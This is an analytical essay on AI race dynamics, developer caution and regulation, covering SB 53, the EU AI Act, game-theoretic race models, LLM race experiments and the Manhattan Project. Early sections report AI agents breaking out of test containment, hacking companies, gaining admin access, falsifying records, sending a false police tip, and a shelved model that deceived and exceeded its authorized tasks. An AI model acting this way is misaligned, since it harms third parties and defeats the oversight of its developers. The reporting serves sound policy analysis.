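Removing safeguards for such a test can be justified, since a developer needs to know what a model could do without them. Biologists also open containers of dangerous viruses to study them, but they do so in sealed rooms. With the models' safeguards removed, OpenAI was relying on containment and monitoring, and both failed. On the proportional reading, OpenAI took too little care with models it considered dangerous.

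OpenAI chose the period that METR investigated and could redact information that wasn't public. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions in drafting the report. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Their findings are therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of how careful the company was.

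The state's figure of more than 80 admitted losses of control during testing is harder to interpret. California says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents, so nobody outside the company can tell how many were serious. Some clearly were, including one in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

### Incidents at other developers

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models between July 30 and September 9. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company judged the models' behavior misaligned because they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

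In October Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

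One of these cases involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. In July it sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The case suggests that a developer can't safely reserve its precautions for its most capable model.

Meta and Google had similar failures. CNN reported that a Meta model hacked another company during testing (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini broke into three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). The Decoder reported in July that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

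OpenAI counted more than 80 incidents and Anthropic four, but these numbers don't measure how careless each company was. The companies counted different things, and a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't. The number of tests also matters. If one company had 80 incidents in 10 million test runs and another had four in 100,000, the second would have five times the rate. No company has published the figures needed to compare rates.

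More capable models are also harder to contain, so the same mistake has worse consequences at the frontier. A weak model accidentally connected to the internet might do nothing with the connection. The incidents are therefore good evidence that the leading developers' precautions had not kept up with their models, but poor evidence that those developers were more careless than smaller ones.

### What the laws could do about the incidents

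SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July attack. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls is also reportable, but only outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The falsified records arguably came close to qualifying, since OpenAI was testing for hacking rather than deception. But a state official told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

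At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, later said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control, and that this might break the law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relied on older laws.

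OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, thinks SB 1047 would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. An audit might well have found the gaps in monitoring, though nobody can know whether OpenAI would have fixed them in time.

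The EU has broader powers but an awkward exemption. On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for companies that have systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the office documents about the break-ins, but it found them insufficient. It sent both companies requests covering security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use of the models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

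Lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission could argue that the break-ins show a failure to assess risks properly. By early December, the Commission had not opened any formal investigations, but it was preparing some that could begin within weeks (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

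Both sets of rules are weak in the same way, because many of their duties begin when a company releases a model. The model that mainly drove the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. California's quarterly summaries do cover internal use, but developers write them and they are confidential. If dangerous behavior can start during testing, the duties need to apply at that stage too.

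John Bailey defends the lighter approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that compulsory transparency is the right place to begin because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. The July attack complicates both arguments, because the public learned about it from voluntary disclosures rather than legally required ones.

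### Comparative safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. Eight outside experts then graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and plans for preventing an existential catastrophe. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores how well companies' published policies identify, measure and reduce risks. Its 2025 scores are percentages of what it considers good practice.

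| Company | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| xAI | D | 18% |
| Z.ai | D | Not rated |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| DeepSeek | D | Not rated |
| Alibaba | D− | Not rated |

The three companies with the strongest models in 2026 also had the three highest grades in the index. This suggests that the most capable developers have been more careful than the rest, which roughly satisfies the comparative reading. But they do much worse on the absolute reading, since their grades are mediocre and no company received more than a D on existential safety.

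Both ratings depend heavily on what companies publish. A large company can hire people to write good policies, and a careful company that publishes little will look worse than it is. The ratings also predate the incidents of 2026, in which the two top-rated companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, failed to contain their models. So a high rating is some evidence of a company's intentions and openness, but only weak evidence that its precautions work.

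The objection that a careful developer would only make way for careless ones is more plausible when the rival has a D than when it is one of the three leaders, whose grades are nearly the same. The index gives little reason, for example, to expect the world to become much more dangerous if Anthropic fell behind OpenAI.

### Models that developers held back

Developers have sometimes delayed or restricted a model to their own disadvantage. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research. It explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million monthly users within two months. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023.

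Anthropic probably lost many customers by delaying Claude's release, although nobody knows whether an early Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT. It stayed at the frontier, since by late 2026 it had one of the strongest public models. The delay did little to prevent a race, because OpenAI started one within months.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to selected organizations, including large technology companies, so that they could repair their software before attackers had equally good tools. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else but still had some large customers and got a lot of publicity, so the net cost is unclear.

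Such a restriction helps only until someone else releases a similar model. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimated that the best models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If the gap was about the same in April, defenders had roughly half a year before anyone could download an equally capable model, and less if another company sold one sooner.

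OpenAI lost less time when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. It had planned to release the model in October, but the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the Wall Street Journal had found the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which became the first model to score 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, though with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The company seems to have lost a month or two of sales but no lasting ground in capability.

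This is evidence of care, but OpenAI also had selfish reasons. State and federal officials were already investigating it, and customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its authority.

None of these decisions required a company to stop training better models, which helps to explain why they reduced capability so little. For the same reason, they mainly protected the public from misuse and faulty products, and did little about accidents inside the developer's own laboratory, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

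### How large the leads are

How much a developer loses by delaying longer depends on how close its competitors are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared benchmark scores to estimate the gap between downloadable and closed models. On December 3, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

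Epoch AI's figure for hacking is about twice Raschka's overall gap, so a company can have a long lead in one dangerous ability and a short one in general. It might therefore be able to take a precaution against cyberattacks without losing its lead, even if a general delay would lose it. Public comparisons also can't measure the stronger models that developers haven't released.

It is hard to say which of the leading companies is ahead. On the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, according to two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, but OpenAI's model came first on the adapted setup. Neither company could count on staying ahead of the other through even a short delay. A closed developer with a three-month lead over the best downloadable model could stay ahead of it through a delay like OpenAI's in the autumn. The six-month pause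 that the signatories asked for in 2023 is twice as long as that lead and would erase it if the other developers kept going.

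## How caution can pass the lead to less careful rivals

A developer that loses its lead by testing may still leave the public better off, depending on what the tests achieve and how dangerous the new leader is.

### Weighing one developer's risk against another's

Suppose one developer is more careful than its rivals. Let q be the probability that it stays ahead, a the risk of a catastrophe if it does, and b the risk if a rival leads instead. The risk to the world is then

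q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose the careful developer has an 80% chance of staying ahead, and the risk is 10% if it leads and 20% if a rival does. The total risk is 12%. Extra testing that halves the developer's own risk to 5% but cuts its chance of staying ahead to 60% would lower the total to 11%. If the rival's risk were 40%, the same testing would raise the total from 16% to 19%.

The testing lowers the risk by 5 percentage points in the 60% of cases where the developer still leads, which takes 3 points off the total. In the 20% of cases where the lead changes hands, the world faces the rival's risk instead of the original 10%. The two effects cancel out when the rival's risk is 25%. In this example, the objection holds only if the rival is more than two and a half times as dangerous as the developer was before the extra tests. Faster precautions are easier to justify. If the testing left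 a 75% chance of staying ahead instead of 60%, the rival's risk would have to be above 85% for the objection to hold.

If both companies start with a risk of 10%, the testing reduces the total risk to 7%, even though the developer that tests often loses.

No developer can measure these numbers. The calculation also assumes the rival's risk is fixed, but a rival may skip precautions to catch up, or take more care once the leader does. Researchers use models of races to try to work out how each side would respond.

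### A race between teams that fear disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

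A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with one ahead by a lead of d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with safety below s − d. It would go just below that and no lower, because further cuts add danger and it has already won. Its expected payoff is then about s − d. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. So the follower overtakes if

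s − d > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses d/e, or complete safety if d/e is more than 1. This agrees with the result in the paper.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. A lead of 0.4 would let the leader double its safety to 0.8. If enmity fell to 0.2 instead, a lead of 0.2 would be enough for complete safety.

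The follower in this example could win only by cutting its safety below 0.2, half the leader's level. It has the same goals as the leader and fears disaster just as much, so it would have to be less careful to win only because it is behind. The objection can therefore hold even if the developers are all equally responsible people.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the leader adjusts its safety level to keep the follower behind. They do not work out what happens if the leader publicly fixes its safety level in advance, but the answer follows from their payoffs. The table shows the result for the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5.

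| Leader's fixed safety | Response of a rival that fears disaster | Risk of disaster | Risk if the rival ignores disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Lets the leader win | 80% | 80% |
| 0.4 | Lets the leader win | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | Overtakes with safety of 0.3 | 70% | 100% |
| 0.9 | Overtakes with safety of 0.7 | 30% | 100% |
| 1 | Overtakes with safety of 0.8 | 20% | 100% |

A leader that holds its safety at 0.5 loses to a rival at 0.3, because the rival expects 0.3 from winning and only 0.25 from letting the leader win. The world is then less safe than in the ordinary race, where safety is 0.4. But a leader that holds 0.9 loses to a rival at 0.7, and the risk falls to 30%. A rival that fears disaster gives up only as much safety as it needs to win, which is very little against a very careful leader. With these numbers, any fixed safety above 0.6 leaves the world safer than the ordinary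 race does, even though the leader always loses.

The result is different against a rival that ignores the danger. That rival takes no precautions, so it beats any leader with safety above 0.2, and disaster is then certain. The leader's best option is to drop to 0.2 itself and accept an 80% risk. The objection therefore depends on how careless the rival is, not just on whether it is less careful than the leader.

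A high level of safety is also hard to maintain. Once the rival has settled just below 0.7, the leader can win by lowering its own level slightly from 0.9. The rival can then lower its level slightly too, and the two end up back at the ordinary result. Nothing in the model prevents this, so the leader would need some way to commit itself to the higher level.

### What rivals know and how many there are

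Armstrong and colleagues also compared races that differ in how much teams know about each other. The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.5.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
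| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their positions. A small cut in safety then gives a team only a slightly better chance of winning. But a team that knows it is a close second can see exactly how small a cut would put it in front, and the leader has to take risks to stay ahead.

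More teams usually mean more danger, since the gap between the best two tends to shrink. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. If capabilities range up to 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

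"Racing to the Precipice" suggests reducing enmity through joint projects, shared discoveries and mergers between teams. Its advice on secrecy is more tentative, because teams that hide their progress find it harder to trust one another. The model can't account for this loss of trust, because each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to what the others do later.

### Racing and pacing

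Real developers can watch each other and adjust their speed in response. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that do this over time and ask when they would pace development without a government requiring it. The paper appeared the same month that Anthropic's chief executive called for pacing.

At every moment, each firm picks a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The disaster rate (the chance of disaster per unit of time) may rise as the firm gets further ahead of safety research.

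A firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, their profits grow faster than if both keep level with safety research, by (1 − g)(α − β). If one slows down while the other races, it gives up (1 − g)α of growth, because its rival's capability keeps eating into its profits. These two amounts divide the possible cases into three ranges:

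- **Disaster rate below (1 − g)(α − β):** racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own behavior, and two level firms cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- **Disaster rate between the two amounts:** racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- **Disaster rate above (1 − g)α:** pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

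When the disaster rate grows with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh make these comparisons using the constant rate that would make racing equally profitable.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and the disaster rate is a constant 0.3. If safety research moves at half of top speed, the two amounts are 0.5 and 1, and the firms race. At 80% of top speed the amounts are 0.2 and 0.4, and the firms might race or pace. At 90% they are 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms pace. The danger is the same in all three cases, but firms give up less by waiting for safety research when it moves faster. When the disaster rate grows with the gap, more patient firms are also more inclined to pace, because the worst dangers of a race come late.

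One of their examples shows how the middle range works. Two firms level with safety research would each get 0.40 from pacing forever and 0.345 from racing forever, measured against their current profits. If a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing. Each firm would therefore rather pace, but only if the other does too.

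In the pacing equilibrium, the leader loses its lead. It waits while the follower races to catch up, and then both advance at the speed of safety research. The follower stops racing when it draws level, because a disaster would end its profits too. This is the best answer to the objection in any of these models, since a self-interested rival might catch up with a careful leader and then become just as careful. It fails if the firms are already too far beyond safety research, because waiting then takes so long and is so dangerous that the leader prefers to keep racing.

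Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If safety research moves at half the top speed of development, a firm that can develop a model secretly for six months can build a lead worth three months of racing before its rival notices. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if rivals find out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore recommend letting outside evaluators track what companies have built but not released.

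This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes races more dangerous. But their finding concerns a single contest, where knowing that a rival is close behind only helps a team decide how much caution to give up. In a long race, a firm that sees a rival abandon shared precautions can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating. AI developers are closer to this second case because they release models every few months and can change course. Their race may become a single contest, though, if one of them thinks the next model will decide everything.

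Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms agree on how dangerous the technology is. A firm that thinks the disaster rate is 0.01 will race even when the true rate is 2, and it will take the lead if its rival waits. The firms also count only their lost profits, not the deaths. If they counted other people's losses, they would pace at lower disaster rates. So they race at many disaster rates that the public would not accept.

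### Short races for a large prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread because others copy them, to model 100 teams that race in pairs. A careful team gives up a little of its earnings at each step, while a careless one gives up nothing and moves 1.5 times as fast but may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. A third kind of team starts out careful and then copies its opponent's last move.

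If the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Two careless teams finish 1.5 times as fast as two careful ones, so they do better on average unless the probability of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%.

Carelessness spreads well beyond that point, however. Suppose a team is equally likely to meet a careful or a careless opponent. A careless team beats a careful opponent and shares the prize with a careless one, so it wins three quarters of the prize on average. A careful team shares the prize with a careful opponent and loses to a careless one, so it averages one quarter. A careless team therefore wins three times as much of the prize, and does so 1.5 times as fast. It is better off than a careful team unless the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, teams become careless even though they would all be better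 off if they were all careful.

In a long race, the earnings along the way matter more than the prize. When the chance of a setback is 60%, careless teams come to dominate short races, while careful teams come to dominate long ones. A developer that believes the decisive breakthrough is only a year or two away is therefore more likely to skip precautions than one that expects decades of ordinary business.

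Han and colleagues also gave careless teams a chance of being caught and losing that step's earnings. This helps careful teams in a long race but makes almost no difference in a short one, because the earnings from one step are tiny compared with the prize. A $1 million fine would probably make just as little difference to a company that expects to win a market worth hundreds of billions.

Han and colleagues conclude that when the probability of a setback is below 33%, careless development is better for everyone and regulation could do harm. This is reasonable when the setback is a bankrupt company, but it cannot apply to a disaster that kills bystanders, because the model counts only what happens to the teams. Han and colleagues checked that their results hold when racing teams share the damage, but this still leaves out people outside the race.

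### Race games with people and language models

These models assume that players respond to payoffs in particular ways, and experiments can test whether people do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play rival technology companies and included 338 of them in their analysis.

In each round, the two players in a pair chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were tied. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the fraction of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe multiplied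 by a maximum risk, which was set at 10%, 60% or 90% for each pair.

In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect 61 points when the maximum is 10%, but only 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. At the two higher maximums, both do far better by always choosing Safe. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once, against an opponent who never does, wins the whole prize by half a step and can expect about 99 points even when the maximum is 90%.

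Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful with a maximum of 90% than with a maximum of 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's willingness to gamble, which the researchers tested beforehand, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied their opponents. When a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead also seemed to reduce a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But that result barely reached statistical significance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out first-round choices.

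The evidence that people copy each other is fairly good, but the evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weak. The researchers found both patterns after their predictions had failed, and they warn that neither proves cause and effect. The players also risked only their own points, whereas an AI company could endanger everyone.

If developers do copy each other, a careful leader may lower its rival's risk as well as its own. In the earlier calculation, where the rival's risk was 40%, extra testing raised the world's risk from 16% to 19%. If the rival copied enough of the testing to bring its risk down to 30%, the total would fall to 15%, and the testing would be worthwhile. But if one company cut corners, the others could copy that too and become less careful.

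Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model of the game. When competition between strategies is strong, the best strategy at 10% is to choose Unsafe every time. At 60% it is to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it is to start with Safe and then copy. The players' behavior changed much less sharply. The version of the model that fits their behavior best includes a lot of random behavior, so it explains less than the close fit suggests.

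In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. The table shows how often the models chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Two players who trusted each other would do well with that policy, because choosing Unsafe together yields slightly more than choosing Safe together only at the lowest risk. People varied much more from one another than any of the models did.

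These percentages are weak evidence of how safe the models are. Instructions that described the company's executive as a risk-taker rather than a cautious person raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time, so a model's sensible-looking choice may not reflect an understanding of the game.

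Adding players did not steadily increase how often the models chose Unsafe. GPT-5-nano chose it 16% of the time in three-player races, 27% in four-player races and 22% in five-player races. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These results don't refute Armstrong and colleagues' finding about the number of teams, because the tests were small and the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

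### The case against racing

In most of these models, the only downside of moving faster is the safety a team gives up to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing also leaves researchers less time to learn how to make AI safe. They reject the view that a country, usually the United States, should put speed first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.

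The usual defense of speed is that safety research needs advanced AI, because researchers can learn only so much from weak models and strong ones can do some of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next arrives, so they get less safety work done at every level of capability.

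Suppose AI passes through four levels before it becomes dangerous at the fifth, and better tools make safety researchers twice as productive at each level as at the one before. If each level lasts a year, they produce 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of research before AI becomes dangerous. If racing shortens each level to six months, they produce half as much, 7.5 units, even though their tools improve just as much.

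The same example shows that the timing of a delay matters. An extra year adds one unit of research at the first level and eight at the fourth. A careful developer could therefore reasonably build a lead early and use it for safety later. This is a good reason to want a lead, and it fits well with Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a significant one. But the plan fails if the developer's early speed makes rivals go faster too, or if the developer never finds the right moment to stop.

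Stopping also matters because many safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, and the results are useful only if somebody can act on them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as capabilities stay within the range that safety methods can handle. When a test shows that the next model would go outside that range, the developer has to be able to hold it back. A developer determined to win can't hold it back, which makes much of its own safety research pointless.

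They also doubt that the winner would gain as much as supporters of racing expect. Rivals might steal the leading model, learn from its public answers or sabotage the data centers it runs on. One country may need a large lead to dominate another, and such a lead would be hard to keep. No country would benefit from the race if the winner lost control of its AI.

The argument can be summarized by changing the payoffs in a game between two countries. The numbers are one country's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

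| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first line is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The last line is a *stag hunt*, in which each side does best by holding back if it expects the other to hold back too.

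Most of the argument depends on the final step, which adds the benefits of cooperation and so raises the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Before that step, on the third line, a country still has no reason for restraint, because racing pays as much as holding back if the rival holds back and more if the rival races. Even with the added benefits, holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the rival races is below two thirds. The payoffs are meant to show an order of preference rather than exact values, so two thirds is only an illustration, but any payoffs in this order have some such limit.

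Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to do so by convincing it that restraint is hopeless. This is plausible for two governments that watch each other closely. But the objection is about a rival that has already decided to race. The argument doesn't help with that case, and they do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

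A race between countries can also end in war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win a conflict. A country might also attack to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They admit that a strike on a nuclear power's data centers seems unlikely while most leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, but think it would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

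They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, in which case American restraint has a fair chance of success. A company with several competitors is in a harder position, because restraint fails if even one of them races ahead. If each of four rivals independently has a 70% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is only 24%. With the payoffs on the last line of the table, that is too low to make holding back the company's better choice.

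## How builders of nuclear and biological technologies behaved, with and without rivals

In the spring of 1939, a few physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission from reaching Germany. Most of the laboratories they approached agreed to hold back their results, but the plan collapsed because one in Paris did not agree.

### Keeping fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried for years about nuclear chain reactions, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. Whether a bomb was possible then depended largely on how many neutrons each split released, and Szilard wanted to keep the answer from Germany. His colleague Enrico Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility and thought it conservative to play it down, while Szilard thought it conservative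 to assume that it would work and take precautions.

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* draws on letters and interviews to reconstruct a plan by physicists to keep their results out of print. They would send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not publish them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's view, and leading British physicists promised support.

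Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had already published the finding that fission releases neutrons, and in April it refused to withhold its estimate of how many. Joliot believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If other scientists published first, his team might lose the credit and the money for its work on nuclear power. He expected the Germans to find out anyway, and a mistaken press report had made it look as if the Americans were already publishing the important results.

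Szilard feared Germany, while Joliot was competing with the laboratory at Columbia University where Szilard and Fermi worked. Germany had no official fission program at the time. After Joliot's team published its estimate on April 22, German scientists wrote to their government about the possibilities of fission, and the government began to support research. Joliot's refusal to withhold the results therefore helped start the program that Szilard wanted to prevent.

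Weart calls the outcome disastrous, which seems too strong. German scientists had discovered fission and could probably have counted the neutrons themselves before long. The French paper also alerted the British government, and Germany never built a bomb.

A second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, worked much better. Fermi lost his temper but then agreed not to publish his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists later measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and relied on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. In June the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. He promised to eventually publish the physicists' work with its original date. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government help.

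By then German troops were overrunning France, and the promise of later credit made it easier for the authors to withhold their findings. Fear of a rival also gives a laboratory a reason to keep its work secret but not to delay it, because stopping would let the rival catch up, while secrecy denies the rival useful information.

One important paper came out just before the committee took control. It described the first step in turning uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. A German physicist noticed the idea, but Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, found that the German army's uranium project did nothing with it. The paper made little difference because nobody in Germany was seriously trying to build a bomb. For the same reason, it is hard to say how much difference keeping the secret about carbon made.

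### The race against a German bomb

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on the American bomb, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no access to intelligence about the German work. He had assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans. His fear seems to have been genuine, but it also supported his case for a faster program.

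The same month, Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, met the physicists working on uranium. Their leader, Werner Heisenberg, was skeptical about a bomb. Germany then abandoned the idea, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. The army had already concluded that the research could not affect the war and had passed it to a civilian agency. Germany spent about 10 million marks on its uranium project during the war and about 2 billion on the V-2 rocket.

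Historians still disagree about how hard the German physicists tried. Mark Walker thinks they did what they could with the resources they had. Popp and colleagues argue that the physicists never worked out how a bomb would function, so a German bomb program "was never started", rather than having failed. Both sides accept that Germany never made the industrial effort a bomb required. Heisenberg, according to Walker, kept his funding partly by arguing that the Americans were probably working on the same thing. American scientists likewise used Germany to justify their research.

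The American fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. The two countries' nuclear programs were at a similar stage until the middle of 1942, and Popp and colleagues think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had started a determined program by about mid-1940. But the fear continued to affect decisions long after Germany had given up on building a bomb.

In late 1942 Compton allowed Fermi to build the world's first nuclear reactor under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago, because a labor dispute had delayed construction at the planned site in a forest outside the city. The scientists knew the reaction might run out of control and destroy the reactor. Compton did not tell the university's president, who he thought would have had to refuse. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes his later explanation that "this answer would have been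 wrong". Fermi raised the power in small steps, with control rods and an emergency crew standing by, and the reactor ran safely on December 2. Compton had exposed Chicago to this danger without asking anyone there, partly to save a few weeks in a race with Germany, which had dropped out six months earlier.

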